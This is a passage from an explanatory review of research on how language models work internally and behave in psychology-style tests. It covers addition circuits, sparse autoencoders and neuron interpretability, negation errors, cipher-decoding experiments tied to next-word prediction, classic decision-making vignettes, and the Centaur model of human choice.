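A model could then add two numbers by adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° (the same place as 6) and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95.

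Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from work on much smaller networks. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes how Nanda and co-authors trained a small model to do modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit. If they restart from 0 after 9, for example, 5 + 7 = 2. Nanda and co-authors found that the model turned the problem into rotation around a circle.

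The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the clock. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched activations computed from a fitted helix into the models, the models kept much of their ability to add. The researchers also found parts of the models that take in the helices for two numbers and produce something close to the helix for the sum, but they could not determine exactly how.

| Study | Models | What the researchers examined | Proposed method |
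|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features | An estimate combined with a memorised last digit |
| Nikankin and co-authors | Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Pythia (6.9 billion), GPT-J (6 billion) | Single neurons | Many simple rules that each support some answers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Pythia (6.9 billion), GPT-J (6 billion) | The geometry of number representations | Adding angles on several circles |

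The last two studies both examined Pythia and GPT-J, so the three accounts can't differ only because each applies to different models. But the accounts largely describe different things. The helix is a way of storing numbers, and a neuron has to detect its pattern in the stored numbers. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 could read the circle with period 10, and one that responds to a range of numbers could read a circle with period 100. Claude's two paths could work the same way, with the last digit coming from a short period and the estimate from a long one. Nobody has checked this in Claude, whose weights are not public.

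The main disagreement is whether the models have a general procedure for addition. A model that added angles exactly could add any two numbers without separate rules for different cases. A bag of heuristics can fail wherever too few rules apply. A large collection of imprecise neurons may approximate the addition of angles, in which case both descriptions would be useful but neither would be exact. Méloux and colleagues found that several incompatible algorithms perfectly fitted the same toy network for XOR, which is a reason for caution here.

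### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes and describe them as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. They also call the selection biased, because the method reveals only the mechanisms that suit it. The addition graph is good evidence about 36 + 59 and similar problems, but it doesn't show that the model always adds this way.

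Error nodes and attention can both leave a graph's explanation incomplete. A graph can show that an error node influenced the answer, but not what the node represents or what caused it, since error nodes have no incoming connections. Any important step that happens there goes unexplained. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph can show what information moved from "36" to the end of the prompt, but not why it moved.

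The tests on the original model also have limits. To change a feature, the researchers hold activations fixed up to a certain layer, so some effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as the switch from 1995 to 1998.

### Google DeepMind changes course

A more practical objection is that features may be of little use even when they are real. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, published negative results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes did this very well, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

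*Methodological disaster zone*, a post on a Stanford website, cites the finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering its output. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams that analysed the same model found different features, and that the features were often vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might be active on any faintly religious text, and on some text with no apparent connection to religion.

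Late in 2025, Nanda's team set out the "pragmatic" approach that became a topic of debate at the Seoul workshop. They proposed to start from a concrete problem, choose a task on which they could measure progress, and try the simplest method first. They would use a complicated method, such as a sparse autoencoder, only if it was shown to work better. They no longer thought that completely reverse-engineering a model was a realistic near-term goal.

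These results count against sparse autoencoders as detectors, but they are weaker evidence against the account of addition. A probe has to be trained on labelled examples of what it detects, and before 2025 few people would have thought to train one for "adds a number near 36 to a number near 60". Lindsey and colleagues make this argument for their method, saying that simple tools may be enough to test a hypothesis once someone has thought of it. They are as cautious as DeepMind's team about safety. They write that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

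### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had introduced superposition to the field, argued that the idea had largely been a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI company Goodfire, he argues that researchers can study neurons directly, without first splitting activations into features. Cammarata had worked with Olah on InceptionV1, and he now interprets its most famous neuron as detecting pointed, V-like shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

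Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion in InceptionV1 on its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in architecture and the same size and training data. In language models, Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

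The essay's most quoted figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90 percent of the poles have one main job. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the two numbers directly. The earlier project used a different model, GPT-2 XL, with weaker tools and a different standard. Cammarata has since judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. So most of the increase came from better tools or a more generous standard, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on whether weak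 activations are included.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from Goodfire, depends less on such judgements. The team had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested whether the descriptions were useful. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The team concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

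Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons could be ignored at any given moment. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small feedforward networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, by only 2.9 percent.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on LessWrong by a group called inneratom-ai (2026), gives reason to doubt that this makes large models simple. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in every family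 of models without experts.

| Family | Size in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also points out that Goodfire left untouched one expert, which processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's procedure, compared with the 7.8 percent Goodfire reported. These measurements are about how many neurons a model needs, so they don't test the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job.

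A single behaviour may involve far fewer neurons than a whole prediction does. As inneratom-ai acknowledges, the research organisation Transluce had shown in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb, the task that Linzen and Gulordava had used to test LSTMs. Transluce also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps in the question about Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues had noted that neurons could replace transcoder features in their graphs and still give useful results. Nikankin and co-authors had found their heuristics by examining individual neurons.

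Even if neurons are readable, superposition may be common elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons of feedforward networks, where interference would cause too much noise. Research at MIT supports her expectation about the residual stream. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of four families of open models (The Decoder, *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*). The models represent tens of thousands of tokens in a space with only a few thousand dimensions by letting the tokens' directions overlap slightly. Researchers who want to read the residual stream may therefore still need something like a sparse autoencoder.

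Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that labels for neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron for pointed objects might do something different in combination with another neuron. Addition shows how this can happen. A feature for sums ending in 5 leaves ten possible answers between 0 and 99, and the estimate from the other path determines which one the model writes.

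## Errors that come from learning to predict words

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's mistakes by considering what it learned to do in training, without looking inside it. A system that learned to predict words should do well when prediction leads to the right answer and badly when it leads to a wrong one. Two studies, one of BERT and one of GPT-4, made this argument using only the models' outputs.

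### "A robin is not a bird"

Psycholinguists study how people process language, often by giving them the beginning of a sentence and measuring what they expect to come next. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) took sentences from several such experiments, hid the last word and had BERT fill it in. To test negation, Ettinger made 72 short sentences using nouns and categories from a 1983 experiment by Ira Fischler and co-authors. Each of the 18 nouns appeared in four sentences, with and without "not" and with a true and a false ending for each.

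| Beginning | True ending | False ending | How often BERT gave the true ending a higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a ... | bird | tree | 100% |
| A robin is not a ... | tree | bird | 0% |

The smaller and larger versions of BERT had the same scores. After "A robin is a", the larger version's five most likely words were "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". After "A robin is not a", they were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". Adding "not" changed the list, but the top two words both made the sentence false.

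BERT did better on some other negative sentences, which Ettinger took from a 2008 study by Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg. Some were sentences that people might naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and others were ones they probably wouldn't, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". The larger BERT always preferred the true ending in the natural negative sentences and never did in the unnatural ones, though each result rests on only eight comparisons. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences were easier because similar statements are more common in BERT's training data.

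Ettinger argues that people use language to work out what a sentence means and whether it is true, whereas BERT learned to use whatever clues best predict a missing word. "Robin" is a strong clue to "bird", but "not" is a poor clue because almost any noun can follow "A robin is not a". Learning what "not" means would therefore have done little to improve BERT's predictions.

### Which human response is the right comparison?

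Fischler's team had measured the N400, an electrical response recorded from the scalp about 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word. It is usually stronger when the word is unexpected. After "A robin is a", people's brains responded as if "bird" was more expected than "tree", and adding "not" did not reverse this. By this measure, people make the same mistake as BERT, although they know that "A robin is not a bird" is false when they have time to think.

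The cloze test is a slower measure, in which people fill in a missing word without time pressure. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who choose it. Ettinger considers this the best available standard for human predictions, and deliberately chose experiments in which people's cloze answers reflected information that the N400 did not. For the negation test, however, Ettinger had to use truth as the standard, because so many words can follow "A robin is not a". This makes the score of 0 percent harder to interpret. "A robin is not a tree" is true, but people rarely have a reason to write it, so even an excellent predictor of text might give "tree" a low probability.

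The right measure depends on the claim. People's considered judgements are the right comparison for deciding whether to rely on a model for facts, and BERT failed that comparison completely. The N400 is the better comparison for the claim that models predict words much as people do in the first moments of reading. The evidence for that claim is mixed. Nieuwland and Kuperberg found that the N400 responded to truth in natural negative sentences but not in unnatural ones, and BERT's successes and failures followed the same pattern.

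BERT and the N400 differed on another of Ettinger's tests, which reversed who does what to whom. The N400 was about the same for "served" in "which customer the waitress had served" and "which waitress the customer had served". The larger BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the sensible version in 86 percent of cases, but by more than one percentage point in only 43 percent. People's cloze answers differed by an average of 23 points. The reversal therefore affected BERT's predictions more than the N400, but much less than it affected the answers of people who had time to think. Ettinger's results show that BERT lacked a reader's considered understanding of "not", but they are weak evidence that it processed language in a way alien to people.

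### Negation in later models

According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a 2023 study of GPT-3 and related models found that larger models were no better with negation and sometimes worse, and that only training on instructions helped. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested were almost perfect on ordinary prompts but significantly worse on negated ones. Negation consistently moved their probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer.

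Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. The figure was 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, the two commercial models in the study. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

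Yoon and colleagues patched activations in four open models and found a likely reason. Negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens heads that supply the general category (a city) and activates neurons that favour a particular alternative, such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong, the weakening may not be enough to prevent that answer. In psychological accounts of negation, by contrast, people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude, so knowing the answer well should help. This difference is better evidence of an alien process than BERT's scores, because it concerns how the models arrive at an answer. But the evidence about people comes from earlier experiments with other materials, and people might also struggle with a question as odd as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

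### From the training task to predicted errors

Ettinger explained BERT's errors after finding them. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues instead used the training task to predict which errors they would find. "Autoregression" means predicting the next word from the preceding ones, and the "embers" are the effects of this training that remain when people use a model for something else.

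Biologists reason in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Traits that suit one way of life can also cause problems in another. Some biologists, for example, attribute human back pain to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* classes this approach as computational-level analysis, cognitive science's term for studying the problem a system solves before asking what procedure it uses.

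GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected its accuracy to depend on three probabilities:

- Task probability is the chance that a random sample of text contains an example of the task.
- Output probability is the probability of the correct answer as a piece of text, whatever the question was.
- Input probability is the probability of the text that the model has to work on.

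It is no surprise that probability matters when a model is guessing the next word of a story. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would also matter in tasks with exactly one right answer, such as reversing a list. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, by which the best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor, called the likelihood, measures how well the input fits a possible output. The second is the output probability. If a message is in code and the method is known, only one decoded message fits. A perfect estimate of the likelihood would be zero for every other message, so the output probability would make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are never perfect, so the output probability can still affect its answer.

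Suppose a coded sentence decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" The table gives made-up numbers for a model that is nearly sure of the right decoding but rates the version ending in "own" as 1,000 times more probable in ordinary text.

| Possible answer | Likelihood | Relative output probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ... of their owl? | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| ... of their own? | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

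The wrong answer gets the higher overall probability, although the model's likelihood strongly favours the right one. GPT-4 made exactly this mistake with this sentence. McCoy and colleagues assume only that the model should behave as if it carried out the multiplication, not that it actually does.

Rare tasks should be harder because the training data contains fewer examples of them, which makes the model's likelihoods less accurate. Rare inputs could cause the same problem, but McCoy and colleagues expected a smaller effect because neural networks often generalize well to new examples of a familiar task.

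### Decoding shifted letters

Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves each letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" To decode a message, you move each letter back by the same number. The procedure is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but some shifts are far more common online. People use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide puzzle solutions on forums. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so many explanations of ciphers do too, and a shift of 1 is the simplest example.

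McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 sentences from a news site with every shift. They told the models which shift they had used and gave an example. The table shows how many sentences the models decoded perfectly.

| Shift | Frequency online | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | Rare | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | Common | 0% | 76% |
| 13 | Most common | 21% | 51% |
| All others | Rare | 0% | Under 3% |

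Task probability, unlike task difficulty, can explain why GPT-4 managed shifts of 1 and 3 but almost never a shift of 2. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 did worse with 13 than with 1 or 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because the mix of forums and tutorials in their sample of web text differed from the mix in GPT-4's training data.

To test the effect of output probability, the researchers kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. They replaced some words to turn "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled most of the words to make "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the original sentences but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones. When the researchers replaced a single word with an unlikely one of similar spelling, both models produced the likely word more often than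 the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and it turned a sentence about a university professor into "To be or not to be". This fits the Bayesian argument, which predicts that the model will fall back on probable text when the likelihood provides almost no information.

Input probability mattered less, as predicted. When GPT-4 was asked to encode sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21 percent for probable sentences and 11 percent for improbable ones. Input probability had no clear effect in several other tasks. The exception was recalling birthdays, which depends entirely on memory. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 percent of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23 percent of the least mentioned.

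A sorting experiment helps to rule out that the rare tasks were simply harder. GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. If reversing an order were difficult in itself, GPT-4 should also have had trouble sorting numbers in descending order. It scored 80 percent on descending order and 82 percent on ascending order, which web pages mention about equally often.

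The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Gemini could not decode the messages, but all the other models did unusually well with a shift of 13. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, so it may have learned a more general method.

### When models work step by step

In most of these experiments, the models had to answer immediately. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time, writing down each step. This helped a great deal, but accuracy still ranged from 26 to 70 percent depending on how probable the answer was. Accuracy also rose at a shift of 13, even though that shift needs the most counting, which suggests that GPT-4 was partly relying on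 memory.

Other errors looked more like careless mistakes in carrying out a procedure. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then recovered between 20 and 25. Moving 25 letters back has the same effect as moving one forward, so a shift of 25 can be easy, and GPT-4 seems to have used both directions. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 was almost perfect. They concluded that step-by-step answers combine memory with real but unreliable reasoning, influenced by probability.

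OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was a better test because its developers had trained it specifically to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that o1 decoded 92 percent of rot-13 messages when the answers were most probable and 47 percent when they were least probable. Both scores were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between probable and improbable answers remained. However, o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 percent accuracy and from the first letters with 100 percent, whereas GPT-4 had scored 3 and 76 percent.

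The scores were so close to perfect that accuracy could no longer show whether one task was harder, so McCoy and colleagues also counted the tokens o1 produced while reasoning. It used far more for second-letter acronyms. They also made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", and o1 again did better in alphabetical than in reverse order. They attribute the improvement to training on reasoning and the remaining effects to next-word prediction, which was probably still a large part of o1's training.

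Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the cipher experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, so GPT-4's 2 percent is no guide to what current models can do. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of the tasks would be harder than others, not that language models couldn't do them. They also suggested letting a model run code, which would avoid the problem because a short program can decode any shift. The study of negation by Yoon and colleagues is the closest recent evidence. A model that repeats "Madrid" because it was confident of that answer is making the kind of error McCoy and colleagues predicted, though in a different task.

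### Do people make the same errors?

People also do better on familiar tasks and read probable sentences more easily, so these errors may not be alien. McCoy and colleagues accept part of this objection. They tested no people, and they say that firm conclusions about how human-like the errors are would require giving people and models the same material. They expect that people, like models, would correct "owl" to "own". In an earlier experiment, people often understood "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle.

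They nevertheless expect the effects to be much weaker in people. Someone who knows how to decode one shift can decode any other, and people should be better at ignoring probability when a task has a definite answer. They also object to starting with tests designed for humans, as machine psychologists often do. Such tests target the mistakes that people make and can miss those that only a model would make. Correct answers don't reveal the differences either, because a model and a person would give the same ones. McCoy and colleagues argue that it is better to work out a model's weak points from its training and then test whether people share them.

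Recent studies have found that models and people often struggle with the same problems. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 42 open models with people on questions about everyday reasoning. The strength of the models' preference for one answer over another helped predict which questions people got right, even after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the number of tokens models use on a problem and the effort it takes people. Both results are evidence against the idea that models reason completely differently from people. But people and models could find the same problem hard for different reasons, and neither study used ciphers or other tasks in which probability should be irrelevant.

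One of the two main cipher results therefore looks more alien than the other. It is hard to imagine a person who can decode a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2. It is much easier to imagine someone decoding "Are they now building a bridge of their ow" and then writing "n" without checking the last letter.

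## Language models in classic decision experiments

Machine psychology began with tests designed for humans, most of them from research on decision-making. Psychologists have collected many problems that people tend to get wrong in the same way, and they explain these mistakes by heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that usually work. A language model that made the same mistakes might be using similar shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues objected that tests designed for humans can miss the errors only a model would make.

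### Twelve written problems

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the model 12 vignettes, short descriptions of a situation followed by a question. The best known describes a woman named Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also an active feminist? Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely. For any two statements A and B,

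P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If 5 in every 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most 5 are feminist bank tellers, so "feminist bank teller" can't be the more likely option. People often choose it anyway, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy, and so did GPT-3.

GPT-3 answered six of the 12 vignettes correctly and made typical human errors on the other six, so Binz and Schulz counted all 12 answers as human-like. This standard was generous because it counted a correct answer as human-like even if most people get the problem wrong. For example, one vignette shows four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the correct answer is A and 7. Most people choose A and 4, but GPT-3 answered correctly.

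Small changes to the vignettes produced answers that were neither correct nor human-like. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 chose A and K. Another vignette described an accident involving a cab in a city where 15 percent of the cabs are blue and 85 percent are green. When asked for the probability that the cab was black, GPT-3 answered 20 percent.

Binz and Schulz concluded that the vignettes could not show whether GPT-3 would pass as a human participant, since these famous problems might have been in its training data. Ong notes that such contamination could explain the human-like errors as well as the correct answers. Textbooks that discuss the Linda problem usually report the wrong answer that people give.

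### Choosing between slot machines

Binz and Schulz therefore also used experiments in which a program writes each trial, so the exact text is unlikely to appear in training data. In one, GPT-3 chose one gamble from each of more than 13,000 pairs. It did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of six well-known human biases, such as preferring a guaranteed gain to a risky one worth slightly more on average.

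The horizon task involves repeated choices between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. Suppose machine J has paid 60, 62 and 58 points, and machine F has paid 55 once. J is the better bet if the player has one choice left, but with six left it makes more sense to try F, because the player has seen only one of its payouts and can use what they learn in the next five choices. Psychologists call this directed exploration, and people do more of it when they have more choices left.

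GPT-3 scored better than people overall. Its average regret, the difference between the expected payout of the best machine and that of the chosen one, was 2.72 points, compared with 3.24 for people. But Binz and Schulz found no directed exploration. GPT-3 tended to choose the machine it had seen more often, and the number of remaining choices made no detectable difference. Binz and Schulz partly attribute this tendency to next-word prediction, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. Induction heads would have this effect, but OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, so nobody outside the company could check whether they were the cause.

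In the two-step task, a player aims a spaceship at one of two planets, reaching it 70 percent of the time and landing on the other 30 percent of the time. Aliens on each planet give the player treasure or junk. Suppose a player aims for planet X, lands on planet Y and finds treasure. A player who simply repeats rewarded actions will aim for X again, while one who has learned how the spaceships work will aim for Y. People mix the two strategies. GPT-3's choices fitted the second, more deliberate strategy, although it had given the intuitive but wrong answer to each of three vignettes that test for deliberate thinking.

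### The bat and the ball

Those three vignettes make up the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs *x*, then

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2*x* = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. GPT-3 answered 10 cents. It gave the same answer when Binz and Schulz changed the puzzle to say that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat.

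Three puzzles are too few for statistical analysis, and these three appear widely online. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) used 150 new puzzles of the same three types, replacing bats and balls with potatoes and cameras, for example. They tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4 and 455 people, who each answered a few of the puzzles.

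| Participant | Correct | Intuitive but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (babbage, a small version) | 15% | About 5% |
| GPT-3 (curie, a larger version) | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003, one of the largest versions) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% |

The remaining answers were wrong in other ways. GPT-1, for example, answered one puzzle with "a lot". The two small GPT-3 models seem to have answered correctly only by accident, because nearly all their correct answers were to a type of puzzle that a model can solve by repeating the most frequent number in the question. Larger models understood the questions better but fell for the trap more often, and davinci-003 fell for it considerably more often than people did. The error then almost disappeared in ChatGPT.

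### Better reasoning or familiar puzzles?

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Hagendorff and colleagues argue that a model cannot deliberate before it produces a word, so an immediate answer must resemble System 1. When the model writes out its steps, it can use the text as a notepad, and this process resembles System 2. ChatGPT usually wrote out its steps, while earlier models answered in a phrase or a sentence.

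Written steps helped the older model. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent and its intuitive errors fell from 80 to 29 percent, though it also made many more errors of other kinds. But written steps can't be the main reason for ChatGPT's success. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give only the shortest possible answer, it still solved 88 percent of the puzzles, compared with about 95 percent without that instruction. The comparison with System 1 is also questionable, since a single pass through a network can include intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues later found such a step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas.

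Contamination is another possible explanation. The puzzles were new, but their structure was not, and a model could have learned from similar ones that the answer to a bat-and-ball puzzle is

(total price − price difference) / 2

Davinci-003 picked up such patterns quickly from solved examples in the prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy from 2 to 92 percent on puzzles that ask how long some number of machines take to make the same number of widgets, which can be solved by repeating the time given in the question. On bat-and-ball puzzles, accuracy rose from 0 to about 78 percent after 30 examples. A model that solves a newly worded puzzle may therefore still be applying a memorised procedure, even though it can't have memorised the answer.

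Hagendorff and colleagues also tested 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as one asking which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, when the church is in Barcelona. Davinci-003 missed the mistake in 72 percent of the questions, even though it answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. ChatGPT-4 identified the mistake in 88 percent, compared with 26 percent for people. No single method solves such varied questions, so this improvement is better evidence that the model's general ability increased.

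The explanation of the bat-and-ball results remains open because the intuitive answer to every puzzle was wrong. Similar puzzles whose intuitive answer is right would help to settle it. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball costs 10 cents, but a model that had memorised the method for solving the original puzzle would answer 5 cents.

### Rules for better experiments

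Binz and Schulz co-wrote the 2024 version of Hagendorff's *Machine Psychology*, which sets out rules for such experiments. Researchers may keep the structure of a published test but should change the wording, characters and order of events. They should use many varied prompts and shuffle the answer options, because models can favour the last one. They need controls that rule out other explanations of the expected behaviour. They should also score answers in more than one way, for example by comparing the probabilities of the options as well as reading what the model writes. An effect that appears under only one method may come from the scoring.

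| Rule | Binz and Schulz | Hagendorff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Famous vignettes, but newly generated trials in the other tasks | New puzzles with a familiar structure |
| Varied prompts | A few altered vignettes; over 13,000 gambles | 50 items of each type |
| Controls | Altered vignettes; contrasting versions of a causal task | Separate checks of factual knowledge; no puzzles without a trap |
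| Several scoring methods | Mostly one answer per question; probabilities for the biases in gambling | One method, sorting answers by hand |

In the causal task, Binz and Schulz told GPT-3 that substance A in wine causes both B and C, then asked it to estimate how many casks would contain C if someone added B by hand. Adding B has no effect on C in this case, and GPT-3's estimate was right. As a control, they also ran a version in which B causes A and A causes C, so adding B should produce more C. GPT-3 gave the same estimates, so its earlier success was probably an accident.

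By 2024, several studies had found that human-like biases had largely disappeared from the newest models. Hagendorff's co-authors were unsure whether the tests had become too easy or had leaked into the training data. Results from GPT-3 are therefore a poor guide to how later models make decisions, but researchers can run the altered vignettes and contrasting causal tasks on any model.

### Training a model to choose like people

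Binz, Schulz and many collaborators then took a different approach, training a model directly on human choices as a hoped-for step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. The training data, called Psych-101, came from 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, with each experiment rewritten as text. A typical passage gives the instructions, then lists what a participant saw, chose and won on every trial.

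The team made Centaur by fine-tuning (further training) Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion weights, on this collection. They left the original weights unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They trained the model to predict only people's choices, not the surrounding text.

To measure how well Centaur predicts people, the team used the average negative log-likelihood,

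NLL = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of choices and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower is better, and guessing 50–50 between two options gives 0.69. The team trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models, the mathematical models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 56 and 57 percent for the choice people made. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

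New participants in a familiar experiment are an easy test, so the team also used experiments that were missing from the training data.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
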